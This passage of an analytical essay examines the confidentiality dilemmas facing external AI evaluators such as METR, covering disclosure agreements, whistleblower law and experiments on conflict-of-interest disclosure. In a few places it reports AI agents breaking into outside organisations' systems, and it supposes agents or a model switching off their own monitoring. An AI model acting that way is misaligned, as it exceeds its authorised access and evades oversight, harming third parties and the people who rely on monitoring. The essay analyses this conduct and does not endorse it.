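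However, a lab may have good reason to ask whether its evaluator is currently testing a competitor's model. Because METR never denies anything, it cannot reassure the lab even when the answer is no. A uniform refusal suits questions from reporters better than questions from a governing body that must decide whether to trust someone. METR reduces the problem by listing its partnerships once it has published the results, so every lab can at least see that METR works with competitors.

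The policy also lets staff comment on AI labs only from public information. They may point out that a lab's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one model scored higher than another in METR's tests. But they should avoid saying that no lab has anything close to a certain ability, because listeners will assume that someone with METR's access is describing unreleased models. The policy flags bets on public forecasting sites for a similar reason.

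### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them. Companies also told METR privately about incidents in which agents had misbehaved. METR therefore held confidential information from four competitors at once.

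METR's agreements with the companies separated what each company would learn from what the public would learn. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, describes private reports prepared for each company. METR said the companies could then approve which nonpublic evidence appeared in the public report but "had no editorial control".

A company could thus keep its secrets out of the report without being able to change METR's conclusions. This division is reasonable because a company has a much better claim to confidentiality over its own records than over an outsider's opinion of its safety. METR's report also disclosed more than the first FrontierMath paper, whose first readers did not know that a company was involved. Readers of METR's report could learn which companies had taken part and what they were allowed to withhold.

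A company that controls the evidence can still weaken a conclusion. If it refuses to release the one fact that supports an alarming finding, METR can publish the finding without that fact, but readers may not believe it. Sometimes METR might not be able to state the finding without revealing the fact. And readers who don't know that evidence is missing may assume they have seen all of it.

METR addressed this last problem in a later investigation. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and METR staff went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that, except where it explicitly notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

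This limited disclosure is useful because readers learn whether the missing material should change their confidence in the findings, without learning what it contains. They have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but if METR said nothing, they would have to trust OpenAI's.

### METR's own security incidents

METR has also had to decide whom to tell about its own failures. In March 2026, attackers stole an access key for an AI company's public models through an application that a METR researcher had accidentally left open to the internet. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits that the company had given METR for free. METR (2026) reports that it alerted the company and kept it informed about the response.

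The company most affected by the theft got the details early. The public learned what had gone wrong on August 31. METR did not name the company, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* referred only to an "unnamed model developer". Outsiders did not need the name to judge METR's security.

The second incident, in May, involved more sensitive material. While attackers were probing its systems, METR accidentally exposed a database through a public website. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive model data, a category that includes results and outputs from private models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR took the connection offline, paid the researcher a reward and found no sign that the attackers had read any nonpublic data.

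METR does not say in its post whether it separately told the companies whose data was exposed. It may well have, and it showed the post to several AI companies before publishing it. The companies whose data was exposed had a strong claim to know, even though METR believed nobody had taken anything, because they had to decide whether to keep trusting METR with their secrets. METR could have told each company about its own data without breaking a promise to any other.

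Some of the companies that saw the post in advance gave feedback, and METR made minor wording changes. It is sensible to let companies check for their own secrets, but letting them suggest wording comes closer to editorial control. METR at least disclosed that it made the changes.

### When one lab's secret shows a danger at another

In early 2026, METR staff tested Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and later that year they tested OpenAI's. METR's *Updates* records that they found new vulnerabilities at both. There is no sign that the two companies shared a weakness, but rival labs easily could. Suppose an evaluator works for labs A and B, which use the same monitoring software, and learns in confidence that agents at lab A have found a way to switch it off.

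Lab B would probably struggle to hold the evaluator liable for staying silent because, like the homeowner in *Kelly v Cooper*, it hired someone it knew was working for competitors. But the homeowner risked only a lower price for his house. A failure of lab B's monitoring could harm people who never agreed to the evaluator's terms, so the evaluator has a stronger moral reason than the homeowner's estate agent had to find a way to warn its client.

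The evaluator's simplest option is to ask lab A for consent. Unlike the drug company in the cardiologist's case, lab A already knows the secret, so the request would not reveal it. The evaluator must not mention that lab B uses the software, but it can ask for permission to warn every lab it works with, or the software's maker. Lab A may still refuse, because there are so few leading labs that the others might guess where the warning came from.

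Lab A could also issue the warning itself. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, describes a voluntary information-sharing agreement among leading AI companies, run through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Labs can publish warnings too. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests, found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and then encouraged other labs to do similar reviews.

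These disclosures are good evidence that one lab's incident can help another find a problem it had missed. But OpenAI's incident had a victim outside the company, so it would have been hard to keep secret. A lab has less reason to publicise a failure that the public hasn't noticed, and the evaluator may be the only outsider who knows about it.

If lab A refuses both to consent and to issue a warning, the evaluator could test lab B for the same weakness and freely report the results to lab B, since they would be lab B's own information. But the evaluator would be choosing the test because of lab A's secret, and a duty of confidentiality can forbid using a secret as well as revealing it. This objection is weaker if the evaluator adds the test to the set it runs on every lab, and weaker still if its contracts let it reuse general lessons. METR already makes its own methods and test tasks widely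 available to its staff and eventually publishes many of them.

At the very least, the evaluator should not assure lab B that its monitoring is sound. An evaluator that vouched for software it had reason to distrust would be repeating Arthur Andersen's mistake with Fund of Funds. But refusing to give an assurance may reveal something if the evaluator has given one to every other lab. Excluding the monitoring software from the work from the start would be safer, but the evaluator can do that only if it foresees the problem.

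METR's published outline of its confidentiality policy contains no exception for a danger at another lab, though the full policy or METR's contracts may contain one. Epoch's public commitments concern funding and access to data, so they don't show whether Epoch has such an exception. In July 2026 METR published proposals for how outside researchers should investigate incidents involving AI agents and share their findings, but these proposals do not release anyone from an existing contract.

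Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning to work with METR on an independent review of incidents involving its own models. That same summer, METR investigated incidents involving OpenAI's models. An evaluator in that position could learn unpublished details of similar failures at two rivals. If something it learned at one would help the other prevent a failure, it would need the first company's consent to share it, unless its contract already allowed that or the law overrode the promise of secrecy.

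## When the law overrides a promise of secrecy

External evaluators rely on a lab's staff as well as its records, and the staff also owe the lab secrecy. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about what they had told outside organisations. Several laws release people from promises of secrecy, but most protect only reports to public officials about suspected violations of law.

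### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the week of September 28, though the exact day is not public. The company confirmed the dismissals on October 1, the day The Wall Street Journal first reported them (Riley, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, 2026). The researchers published a letter on October 8, and OpenAI answered it on Friday, October 9. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, writes that the company "said on Friday that it fired" them, which may be why some accounts date the dismissals to October 9.

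OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. It did not describe the violations.

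Korbak had been METR's technical contact during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the reason she received concerned an executive's email. She had been given access to it for recruiting, and said that she had asked the IT department to remove that access but that it had not done so.

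*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, is addressed to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

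The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said that it agreed with their recommendations and that it did not fire people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment. Without the policies or the findings of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders cannot tell whose account is right.

### Who decides what staff may tell an evaluator

By inviting METR to investigate, OpenAI had agreed to let it learn some of its secrets. The remaining dispute was over how far that consent went, and whether an employee working with METR could decide for himself that it covered a particular fact. METR's confidentiality rules make a leak less likely, but a company that trusts an evaluator may still want to choose what the evaluator learns.

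The lab and its employees each have a reasonable claim to decide what employees may tell an evaluator. If the lab must approve every conversation, the evaluator may never hear about problems the lab has missed or would rather hide. But the lab cannot reliably protect its trade secrets, or information it holds for other people, when each employee decides alone. A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Riley reports that Aschenbrenner attributed his dismissal to sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

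OpenAI kept most of the control when it set terms for new evaluations that November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would work inside the company. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance may approach Apollo's assessors, but the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

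Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo may not publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This limited disclosure helps readers but does not protect an employee who tells Apollo more than OpenAI allows.

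*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for another of the four, the nonprofit Transluce. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it is not fully outside the organisation, but it can act on evidence that the public cannot see.

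Anthropic promised broader access, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Even this access depends on the company's consent. An employee who wants to tell an evaluator something her employer has forbidden her to share must look to the law for protection.

### Confidences that conceal wrongdoing

Courts have long refused to protect some secrets because keeping them would help a wrongdoer. In *Gartside v Outram* (1856), a firm of English wool brokers tried to stop its former clerk from revealing what he said were frauds on its customers. The judge, Wood V-C, held that there could be no confidence "as to the disclosure of iniquity", so the firm had no right to the clerk's silence if his allegations were true.

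Whether the exception applies also depends on who receives the information. In *Initial Services v Putterill* (1967), a former sales manager of a laundry company gave a newspaper documents that he said showed price-fixing. The Court of Appeal refused to strike out his defence. Lord Denning said that the exception covered misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest, but only if the disclosure was to someone with a proper interest in receiving it. That would usually be the police or a regulator, and only some wrongs would justify going to the press.

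An American case comes closer to the position of an external evaluator. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying* (1972), a company had contracted to survey an oil well and keep the results confidential. It found that the well slanted under neighbouring land and told the people who held the oil rights there. The well's operators sued for breach of contract, but a federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise because enforcing it would discourage people from revealing crimes.

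Anyone who owes secrecy can rely on this exception, including a director or an evaluator. It can also cover disclosure to a private person, as it did in *Lachman*. A board or panel might therefore qualify as a recipient if it were the victim of the wrongdoing or had the power to stop it. But the neighbours in *Lachman* were losing their own oil, so an evaluator that learned of fraud at one lab could not use the case to justify telling every organisation interested in the information.

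The exception is risky to rely on because the disclosure comes before a court decides whether the exception applies. The accountants in *Wagenheim* warned other clients about Consolidata and lost in court. A speaker can also reveal too much. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud on the US government copied tens of thousands of pages of company documents. A federal appeals court enforced her confidentiality agreement because she had taken far more than her claim justified.

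### Reports to the securities regulator

Rule 21F-17 gives people more certainty, but about a narrower set of facts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, adopted it in 2011. The rule forbids anyone to impede an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, expressly including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It exempts certain information that lawyers hold about their clients.

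A company can break the rule even if it doesn't stop anyone from reporting. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline if they discussed the interviews without approval from KBR's lawyers. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had stopped someone from reporting. The SEC has since applied the rule to privately held companies. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked it to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements with its staff broke the rule.

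The rule protects any "individual", so it covers a director, an unpaid adviser or an evaluator's employee as well as the lab's own staff. It applies only to reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. If a lab told investors that its model had passed a safety test it had failed, someone who knew the truth could report it, but the rule would not cover a report about the model's danger alone.

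A different law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, can protect employees who report to a private board. It bars listed companies and their contractors from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of fraud to a supervisor or to someone working for the company who has authority to investigate. An audit committee probably qualifies, but an outside evaluator with no authority over misconduct at the company probably does not.

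### Trade secrets

Much of what an evaluator learns about a lab, such as its training methods, may be a trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose such a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal.

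This immunity extends beyond employees and beyond any one field of law. An evaluator's researcher who suspects a crime at a lab can take the evidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, who can advise her privately on whether her suspicion is well founded. The immunity does not cover disclosure to boards, advisory panels or other evaluators. Telling a board's lawyer to help the board make a better decision would also fall outside the Act, because the purpose would not be to report or investigate a violation.

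The Act's immunity covers liability under trade-secret law but does not mention claims for breach of contract, so a lab might still sue over a nondisclosure agreement. The immunity also does not always end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had given company documents to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts let the employer's claim continue because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity applied.

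### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual because it can protect a warning about a danger even when no law has been broken. It forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to prevent a "covered employee" from making certain disclosures, or to retaliate against her for making them. She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the Act's safety and transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

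The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise in one of several ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

California's law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover outside advisers, evaluators' staff or directors who are not employees. An earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have protected a wider group that included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

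Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, even if the lab has hired them to look for that danger, so SB 53 would not protect an employee merely because she had told an evaluator about the risk.

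The board is in a better position because large developers must have an anonymous internal channel for these reports and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, though a report accusing an officer or director need not go to that person. A report made directly to a director may also qualify if the director has authority over the employee. It is less clear whether a report to a committee of a parent organisation's board would qualify, and a report to an independent advisory panel with no power over staff would not.

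SB 53 also indirectly helps people it does not cover. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A researcher at an evaluator who suspects that a lab is knowingly concealing such a risk in its public statements could therefore report the suspected violation to an official and use the trade-secret immunity, although SB 53 would still not protect her from retaliation.

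### Wider protection in a US bill and in Europe

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Congress had not passed it by the end of that year, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. They would not be able to sign away this protection.

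As introduced, the bill covered disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and people working for the employer who could investigate misconduct. A lab's directors might fit that last description, but an evaluator generally would not. The bill would therefore protect more speakers than SB 53, but it would not give evaluators a general right to hear what a lab's staff know.

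The EU's whistleblower directive protects members of a company's management or supervisory bodies, including non-executive directors, as well as contractors' staff and volunteers. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. A person can report internally or to a public authority, and can go public in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public interest. In each case, the person must have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach has occurred or is likely to occur.

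### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

Most of these rules permit disclosure without requiring it. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) went further. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior ordered that no further action be taken. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

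The California Supreme Court allowed her parents to pursue a claim against the therapists. It held that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court said that the protection of a patient's confidences ends when the public is in danger, so the therapist may have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps.

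Even then, the court said, a therapist should reveal a patient's confidences only when necessary to avert danger, and do so discreetly. Tarasoff needed to know that Poddar had threatened her life, but not everything else he had said in therapy.

Justice Clark argued in dissent that patients would stop confiding in therapists, and that dangerous people would then go untreated. AI labs could similarly argue that companies might show METR less if it might have to report whatever alarmed it. The argument is weaker for labs than for patients because a law can require companies to admit evaluators, but the argument is still a reasonable one while access is voluntary.

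Later decisions and laws kept the duty narrow:

- In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a juvenile offender who had said that he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood. He did so within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable child.
- In 1985 California's legislature limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient had communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.
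- The Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt the duty in *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999). A patient had told his psychiatrist that he felt like killing his stepfather, and later did. State law allowed the psychiatrist to tell the police or medical staff, but not the family.

It would be hard to apply *Tarasoff* to an AI evaluator. American law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from someone else's conduct, and the court made an exception because of the therapist's relationship with the patient. An evaluator that tests a model for a few weeks has no comparable relationship with the lab, and the people in danger are usually unknown. If a weakness at one lab also threatens another that uses the same software, the second lab is identifiable, but the harm may fall on someone else.

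The English case *W v Egdell* (1989) is a better fit, though it allows disclosure without requiring it. W had killed five people and was in a secure hospital. His lawyers hired a psychiatrist, Dr Egdell, to support his case for a move towards release. Egdell found that W was still dangerous and still interested in explosives. The lawyers withdrew W's application and kept the report to themselves, so Egdell sent it to the hospital, which forwarded it to the government at his urging.

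The Court of Appeal held that the risk to the public justified the disclosure. Like many evaluators, Egdell was an independent expert hired by one side, and he gave his report to those responsible for deciding W's future. The judges accepted that he could not have sold its contents to a newspaper. A court might extend this reasoning to an evaluator who warned a regulator about a dangerous model. It would be harder to extend it to an evaluator who warned a rival lab or a private advisory panel, which would have no authority over the model.

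### Serious risks that break no law

A gap remains for people who know about a serious danger that breaks no law. In a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many risks of AI are not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff raise such risks anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, which could be an evaluator.

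OpenAI answered that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both are internal, so neither would let an employee take a concern to an outside expert. SB 53 has since narrowed this gap for some lab employees, but not for an outsider who learns the same fact under a nondisclosure agreement.

Suppose an academic on an AI lab's safety advisory panel learns that the lab's new model can sometimes switch off its own monitoring. The lab decides to use the model internally anyway, which its published safety policy allows, and it has misled nobody. The academic can usually raise the matter with the lab's directors, because the secret belongs to the company they govern. If they accept the risk, she has no clear legal right to tell anyone else. She has no violation to report to the SEC or to disclose under the trade-secret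 immunity, and she is not a covered employee under SB 53.

An English court might be more sympathetic. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The company had not necessarily done anything wrong, but the Court of Appeal allowed publication because the risk that drivers could be convicted on unreliable evidence was a matter of serious public interest. Even so, the academic would have to predict how a judge would weigh a probability of harm against the lab's secrecy, and she could be liable if she guessed wrong.

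Her position is harder still if she also advises a second lab that is about to adopt the same monitoring software. The second lab is a private company, so the statutes on reporting to officials would not protect her if she warned it. She would need consent to pass on the warning, as would a doctor who had seen early signs of harm in another company's drug trial.

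## How the rules compare and whether disclosure works

The laws that override secrecy do not cover most conflicts of duties, which fall under the ordinary rules for directors, advisers, arbitrators and experts. These rules differ in how much a member must disclose and in who bears the consequences when she cannot disclose that much. The table numbers four levels of disclosure: that a secret exists (1), its subject (2), whose it is (3) and its content (4).

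| Role | What she must disclose | Can agreement be inferred? | If the party owed secrecy refuses consent | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of two companies | Level 3, with the extent of her interest; level 4 only in unusual cases such as *Weinberger* | Sometimes, from the board's practice or the purpose of her appointment | She stays out of both sides of the matter or gives up a seat | The director, if she took part and cannot prove the deal fair |
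| English solicitor | Level 4: anything relevant she knows | No; the client must clearly agree to hear less | She declines the second client; if she acts for both, she owes both duties in full | The solicitor, who pays damages |
| American lawyer under Model Rule 1.7 | Whatever the client needs for informed consent, which can mean level 4 | No; each client's consent needs written confirmation | She declines the work or withdraws | The lawyer, who loses the work, and a client who must find another lawyer |
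| Estate agent, and often an accountant | Nothing beyond what the client already expects | Yes; a client who knows the trade accepts the agent's silence | She keeps the secret and carries on | The uninformed client |
| Arbitrator in England | Levels 2 and 3: that a related case exists, and which party is common to both | Yes, for that much, from the customs of the trade | She declines the later appointment | The arbitrator, who loses a fee |
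| Member of a drug-trial committee | Level 3 at appointment, as the FDA recommends | No; sponsors typically consent expressly | She keeps the secret and presses the first committee to act | Patients in the second trial |
| External evaluator | Whatever its contracts require | Perhaps, from a published disclosure policy | It keeps the secret or declines the work | The uninformed lab and the public |

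The courts inferred in *Halliburton* that the party owed secrecy had permitted a short disclosure, and in *Kelly* that the client had accepted that he would be told nothing. Inferring agreement can therefore give a governing body either more information or less.

### Why the rules differ

The rules differ most between solicitors and estate agents because their clients could expect different things when they appointed them. Expectations also explain why arbitrators in shipping disputes need not disclose overlapping cases that everyone in the trade takes for granted.

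It also matters whether the member decides or only advises. An arbitrator with a hidden tie may decide unfairly, and the parties can judge that risk once they know about the tie. A solicitor can do harm by leaving out a fact, and telling her client who else she acts for does not reveal that fact. This is why the solicitor's duty extends to level 4 and the arbitrator's usually stops at level 3. Members of a drug-trial committee formally only advise, but the sponsor cannot see the data behind their advice, so they can do harm both by judging unfairly and by leaving out facts.

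When a member cannot make a required disclosure, what happens next depends partly on how easily she can be replaced. Before a case begins, the parties can easily choose another arbitrator, so one who cannot disclose must decline the appointment. Once hearings are under way, a failure to disclose is not enough by itself to remove an arbitrator. The specialists that trial committees need are scarce, which may be why the FDA has tolerated members who serve on two committees.

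The loss usually falls on someone who could have avoided the conflict. The solicitor and the arbitrator could have refused the work, and the homeowner could have asked his agent for different terms. Patients in a second drug trial had no such choice, so the rule for trial committees is the hardest to defend.

### An experiment with jars of coins

Most of these rules assume that people make better decisions once they know about a conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. The rest were advisers, who examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Advisers gave estimators a written suggestion for the value of each jar.

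An estimator earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a larger error, and nothing for an error of more than $5. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted their estimators to be accurate. Advisers in the other two groups earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. Estimators in one of these two groups learned of this incentive from a bold note on the adviser's form, while those in the other did not know about it. One randomly chosen round counted for payment.

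Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

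Disclosure made the advice worse by $4. Estimators seem to have trusted it less, since the gap between advice and estimate grew from $5.17 to $7.64, but this was too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors grew significantly. The rise in their estimates was not statistically significant, and the fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

Estimates in the disclosed group were almost exactly right on average, because students tended to undervalue the coins and inflated advice brought their estimates closer to the true value. The group still did worse because individual guesses were often far too high or far too low. The researchers therefore also measured errors against what advisers without a conflict privately thought the jars were worth. By this measure, disclosure raised the average error from $4.52 to $6.20.

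The researchers offered two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers who expect listeners to discount what they say may exaggerate to compensate ("strategic exaggeration"). Disclosure may also make advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned ("moral licensing").

### Later experiments

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) describes a study in which the same team replaced the coins with houses in Pittsburgh and had estimators guess their sale prices. Each estimator now kept the same adviser for four rounds and had detailed information about the property. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,394. Estimators discounted the advice significantly this time, but *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they still earned less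 when the conflict was disclosed.

Robertson (2011) repeated the estimators' half of the coin experiment online, using the average advice from the original study. Errors again rose with disclosure, from $4.85 to $6.49 on the researchers' adjusted measure. Because the advice came from the original study, this confirms only that recipients failed to correct for worse advice, not that disclosure makes advisers give it. Robertson also found that people with no adviser were off by $11.65 on average. Estimators who rejected biased advice had only their own poor guesses to use, so disclosure might help more when recipients know nearly as much as their advisers.

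Other researchers did not find that disclosure does harm. In the experiment reported in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013), advisers gave deceptive advice equally often with and without disclosure, and did not think deception more acceptable after disclosing. Some researchers found benefits. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that Koch and Schmidt found disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build reputations and recipients got feedback, and that Church and Kuang found the same when recipients could punish bad advice.

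Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Advisers often knew a narrow range of true values, so a suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. Real advisers are more often biased without realising it, and nobody can prove what they believed. Cain was defending his own findings, but this is a fair criticism when the conflict is financial. It applies less well to conflicts of duties, in which the member knowingly withholds a definite fact. If the fact later comes out, as Rokison's second appointment did, she cannot blame her silence on unconscious bias.

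The evidence for moral licensing has also weakened. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) reports replications of a random sample of experiments on whether good behaviour makes people feel free to behave badly. The effect appeared in 73% of the findings from the original experiments but only 8% of those from the replications. Don Moore, who co-wrote the coin study, was on the replication team. None of this rules out strategic exaggeration. Licensing may also persist in public settings, such as when a director declares a conflict in front of her colleagues. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments, reports a stronger effect when other people were watching.

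The fairest reading is that disclosure sometimes makes advice worse, and that recipients often correct for it badly even when it doesn't.

### Does a board do better than a student?

Students in the experiments could only adjust their guesses when an adviser was biased, but a board can send the conflicted member out of the room, ask someone else for advice, or postpone the vote. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence against letting a member carry on as before after disclosing a conflict.

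Expertise alone does not seem to solve the problem. In a trial covering nearly 1,500 papers submitted to a medical journal, peer reviewers did not take authors' conflicts into account. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) attributes this to a lack of clear guidelines on how reviewers should handle a conflict. Robertson describes a similar result among physicians. Learning of a conflict behind the research did not significantly change their willingness to prescribe a new drug. A governing body that has not decided in advance how to respond to a declaration may note it and take no further action.

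Board members can consult other members, which helps somewhat. When the coin researchers gave people both a conflicted and an unconflicted adviser, people put less weight on the conflicted advice. But Loewenstein and colleagues report that this worked only when recipients knew which adviser was which, got both opinions at once, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. Directors who hear from a conflicted colleague this month and an outside expert next month would not meet the second condition.

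A member should also leave before the discussion starts. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that whoever supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Directors who have heard a colleague's view may likewise be unable to disregard it, even after they learn of her conflict.

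Social pressure may make board members worse than strangers at using a disclosure. In one experiment, advisers earned a reward only if the other person chose the worse of two dice lotteries. Among people advised to choose the worse one, 52% did so when the adviser hid this interest and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. Loewenstein and colleagues found that disclosure made people trust the advice less but feel uncomfortable rejecting it, partly because that would imply the adviser was corrupt. Directors who have worked together for years, as some of OpenAI's had with Shivon Zilis, could find it even harder to reject a colleague's advice.

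Governing bodies also do not always use their power to exclude conflicted members. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* reviews 18 studies, in which the share of meetings with a conflicted voting member ranged from 15% to over 70%. Pham-Kanter found that members who sat on an advisory board for the drug's sponsor alone had about five times the odds of voting in its favour, but members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no such bias. An expert with several clients may be less biased than one with a single client, yet hold more secrets. Rules designed to prevent financial bias can therefore miss conflicts of duties or exclude the wrong people.

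### What a recusal reveals

Recusal removes a member's influence more reliably than a warning does, but her absence also gives her colleagues information. Suppose a member of an AI lab's safety panel also advises a cloud company that stores the lab's models. She attends three of the panel's quarterly reviews of the company's security, then leaves the room for the fourth because the company has told her in confidence that hackers have broken in.

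Even if she keeps her promise to tell no one, her colleagues can infer much of the company's secret when she leaves the room. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance in any quarter that the company is hiding a break-in. They expect her to leave in 80% of the quarters with a break-in and, for unrelated reasons, in 4% of the others. In 1,000 quarters, she would leave 40 times because of a break-in and 38 times for some other reason, so when she leaves, the chance of a break-in is about 51%.

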